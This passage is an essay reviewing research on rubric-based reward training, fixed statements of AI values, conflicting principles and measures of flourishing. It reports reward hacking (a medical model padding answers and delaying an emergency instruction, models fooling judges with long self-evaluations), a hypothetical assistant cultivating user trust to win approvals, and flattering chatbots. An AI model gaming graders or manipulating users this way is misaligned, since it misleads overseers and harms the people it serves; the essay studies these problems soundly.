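*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports a medical version of the holiday problem. A model trained on a weighted sum of rubric criteria learned to make up for missing the most important decision by adding advice that nobody had asked for. In one emergency, its answer ran for 2,165 characters before telling the person to call 911. After training, the model met more of the rubric's criteria, but its answers were less appropriate by doctors' criteria that the researchers had kept out of training.

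The researchers then grouped the criteria so that an answer earned a group's points only if it met every criterion in the group. This recovered a third of the loss without rewording the criteria. A rubric with the right criteria can therefore still reward the wrong answer because of how it adds up the points. In the holiday example, if an answer earns the 5 points for the first two criteria only when it meets both, A still scores 5 but B drops to 4.

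Other faults come from the judge. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* cites models that fooled the judge with long evaluations of their own answers. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) found that training on rubrics at first improved performance on unfamiliar tasks, then made it worse. Its method scores a random selection of the criteria at each step, which makes any one rubric harder to exploit. *RubricArmor* (2026) tries to repair weak criteria before training. These methods make rubrics safer to use, but a rubric is still only a description of the good.

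A developer can also use a written principle without training the model to maximise a score. It can put the principle in the model's instructions, or have a model use the principle to criticise and rewrite answers, then train on the rewritten versions. The criticism can affect the training because it changes the text that the model imitates. The model has no score to exploit, though it may learn to sound principled without understanding the principle.

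### The specification trap

Words can also go out of date. Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, argues that no fixed statement of values will be enough for highly capable, autonomous systems, whether it consists of numbers or sentences. In outline, the argument is:

1. Facts about what people choose don't establish what is right. The same choice may express a moral commitment, a whim or a misunderstanding.
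2. Human values conflict, and there may be no correct way to weigh them.
3. Powerful systems change the world, and this changes what the words in their instructions mean.
4. The remedy for each problem runs into one of the others. Collecting more choices doesn't help if the choices reflect conflicting values. Keeping several objectives separate doesn't help if the objectives change their meaning. Newer choices don't help if people still describe them with outdated concepts.
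5. A fixed statement will therefore fit the world less well as systems become more capable.

One of Spizzirri's examples is consent. Suppose a rule requires an assistant to get its user's approval before doing anything important. After a year of friendly conversation, the user trusts the assistant and approves whatever it suggests. She has consented in the sense the rule's writers intended, but the assistant may have built up her trust because trusting users are easier to deal with.

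The example is a good objection to a reward that counts approvals, but a weaker one to a principle stated in words. Spizzirri explains in ordinary language what is wrong with this kind of consent, and a model that understood the explanation could apply it to a rule about respecting autonomy. Courts apply old laws to new cases in a similar way, and OpenAI compares the Model Spec to a constitution that needs case law. The objection becomes stronger again if training rewards the model for satisfying a grader that still uses the old idea of consent.

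The first step shows that data about choices don't logically entail a moral conclusion. But children also learn about kindness from what people do and say, and most learn it fairly well. Spizzirri would probably reply that children go on learning, while a trained model's values are fixed. He thinks the trap occurs at *closure*, the moment when a statement of values stops responding to the activity it governs.

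Companies can reply that they revise their documents. Spizzirri answers that each revision only creates a new fixed target. That is true, but how much it matters depends on how quickly the world changes between revisions. A three-month-old principle may be adequate for recommending books. Spizzirri accepts fixed statements for limited tools that people monitor, and thinks current methods work as well as they do because of frequent updates.

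He would like autonomous systems to have values that develop through continuing contact with people, so that a system could revise its goals and even its concepts. He leaves the design and the tests to later papers, and recognises that such values might drift or be manipulated. A system whose values depended on its users' responses could also influence those users, as the recommender did when it turned Bob into a conspiracy theorist.

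Spizzirri also cites tests in which models with access to tools pursued harmful goals more often than ordinary evaluations had suggested. These results fit his argument, but they don't show that fixed values were the cause, because the models could have learned the wrong values in the first place.

### When principles conflict

"Be helpful" and "be harmless" conflict whenever a useful answer is also dangerous. Spizzirri points out that including both in a constitution does not resolve the conflict. A trained model has to favour one in each such case, so it learns some way of weighing them that its designers never wrote down and may be unable to inspect.

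OpenAI's order of authority resolves some conflicts, because a hard safety rule always overrides a user's request. It is less useful for norms that OpenAI does not rank, such as directness and warmth, which can conflict when someone asks for an opinion on his bad novel. Laukkonen and colleagues warn that a model that judges between such norms becomes a "black-box moral arbiter".

With thick models, one can also look for a broader value that explains when each of the others matters, as Edelman and colleagues suggest. Respect for the other person, for example, can explain why honesty comes first when the novelist is about to give up his job, and tact when he is reading aloud at his birthday party. This often works between people, but it won't resolve every conflict, because two people who both value respect may still disagree about what it requires. Cards and arrows at least make the disagreement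 visible, which weights hidden in a network do not.

### Whose idea of a good life?

A system that aims at a person's growth may start to overrule her. Lehman relies on Fromm's idea of respect to prevent this, and in his experiment the system gave more weight to what users told it than to its general assumption that long hours on social media are bad for people. He also wants users to be able to switch the system off or replace it. He suggests that the system use several independent accounts of loving action, do what they agree on, and avoid anything that is deeply harmful according to any one of them.

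Laukkonen and colleagues include a similar idea in their definition. They say that people and communities should write their own accounts of flourishing, and that a user who only wants a system that follows instructions should be able to have one. They distinguish guidance that experts impose on a person from guidance she has authorised, which they compare to advice from a doctor or lawyer, where the client makes the final decision.

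This is a sensible safeguard, but it works best for users who know what they want and say so. Most people probably won't write an account of flourishing, so they will get the company's default. Permission can also become outdated. Suppose a reader asks a recommender in January to steer her towards difficult novels, and in June, after a hard day at work, asks for a thriller. A system that puts lasting projects above impulses might offer her *Ulysses* instead. She may be grateful, or she may no longer want to read difficult novels. It would be better to give her the thriller and ask later whether she still does.

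Even the format of a thick model can influence what people say. In the interviews, some participants wanted the chatbot to tell the girl not to have an abortion because the Bible forbids it. After reflection, they spoke of helping her to consult trusted mentors and connect the choice with her faith. Klingefjord and colleagues regard this as moving from a slogan to the value behind it. Participants could edit their cards, but the new wording may still leave out the main point for someone who thinks obeying scripture is what matters. The format makes agreement easier by excluding slogans, and part of that agreement may come from leaving out views like this one.

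### New measures of flourishing

Finding out whether a system helps people flourish takes long, expensive studies, so Laukkonen and colleagues suggest looking for early signs, such as whether users feel more independent, more competent and closer to other people. These are better signs than time spent on a website. But a chatbot trained to increase these feelings could make users feel competent by praising everything they did. The people who discussed their quarrels with a flattering chatbot felt more in the right without having learned anything about the quarrel.

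Lehman expects this problem and thinks that a rich description of love, with many connected principles and examples, will be harder to exploit than a single measure. The rubric experiments weaken the simplest version of this idea, because a rubric also contains many criteria, and a model could still exploit their sum. Many principles may help if a system has to satisfy the important ones together, if the criteria vary, or if people regularly check the results. Nobody has yet shown how well this works for something as broad as flourishing.

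Another of Laukkonen and colleagues' suggestions looks more promising. They would count help as successful if the user completes the task and also gains the skill to do it alone. A tutor who praised a student of Greek without teaching her anything would fail this test, because she couldn't read Homer without him. But a system could steer people towards skills that are easy to teach, and many goods aren't skills. For example, a chatbot might teach someone to start conversations and remember birthdays, and she could pass every test of those skills without making a friend.
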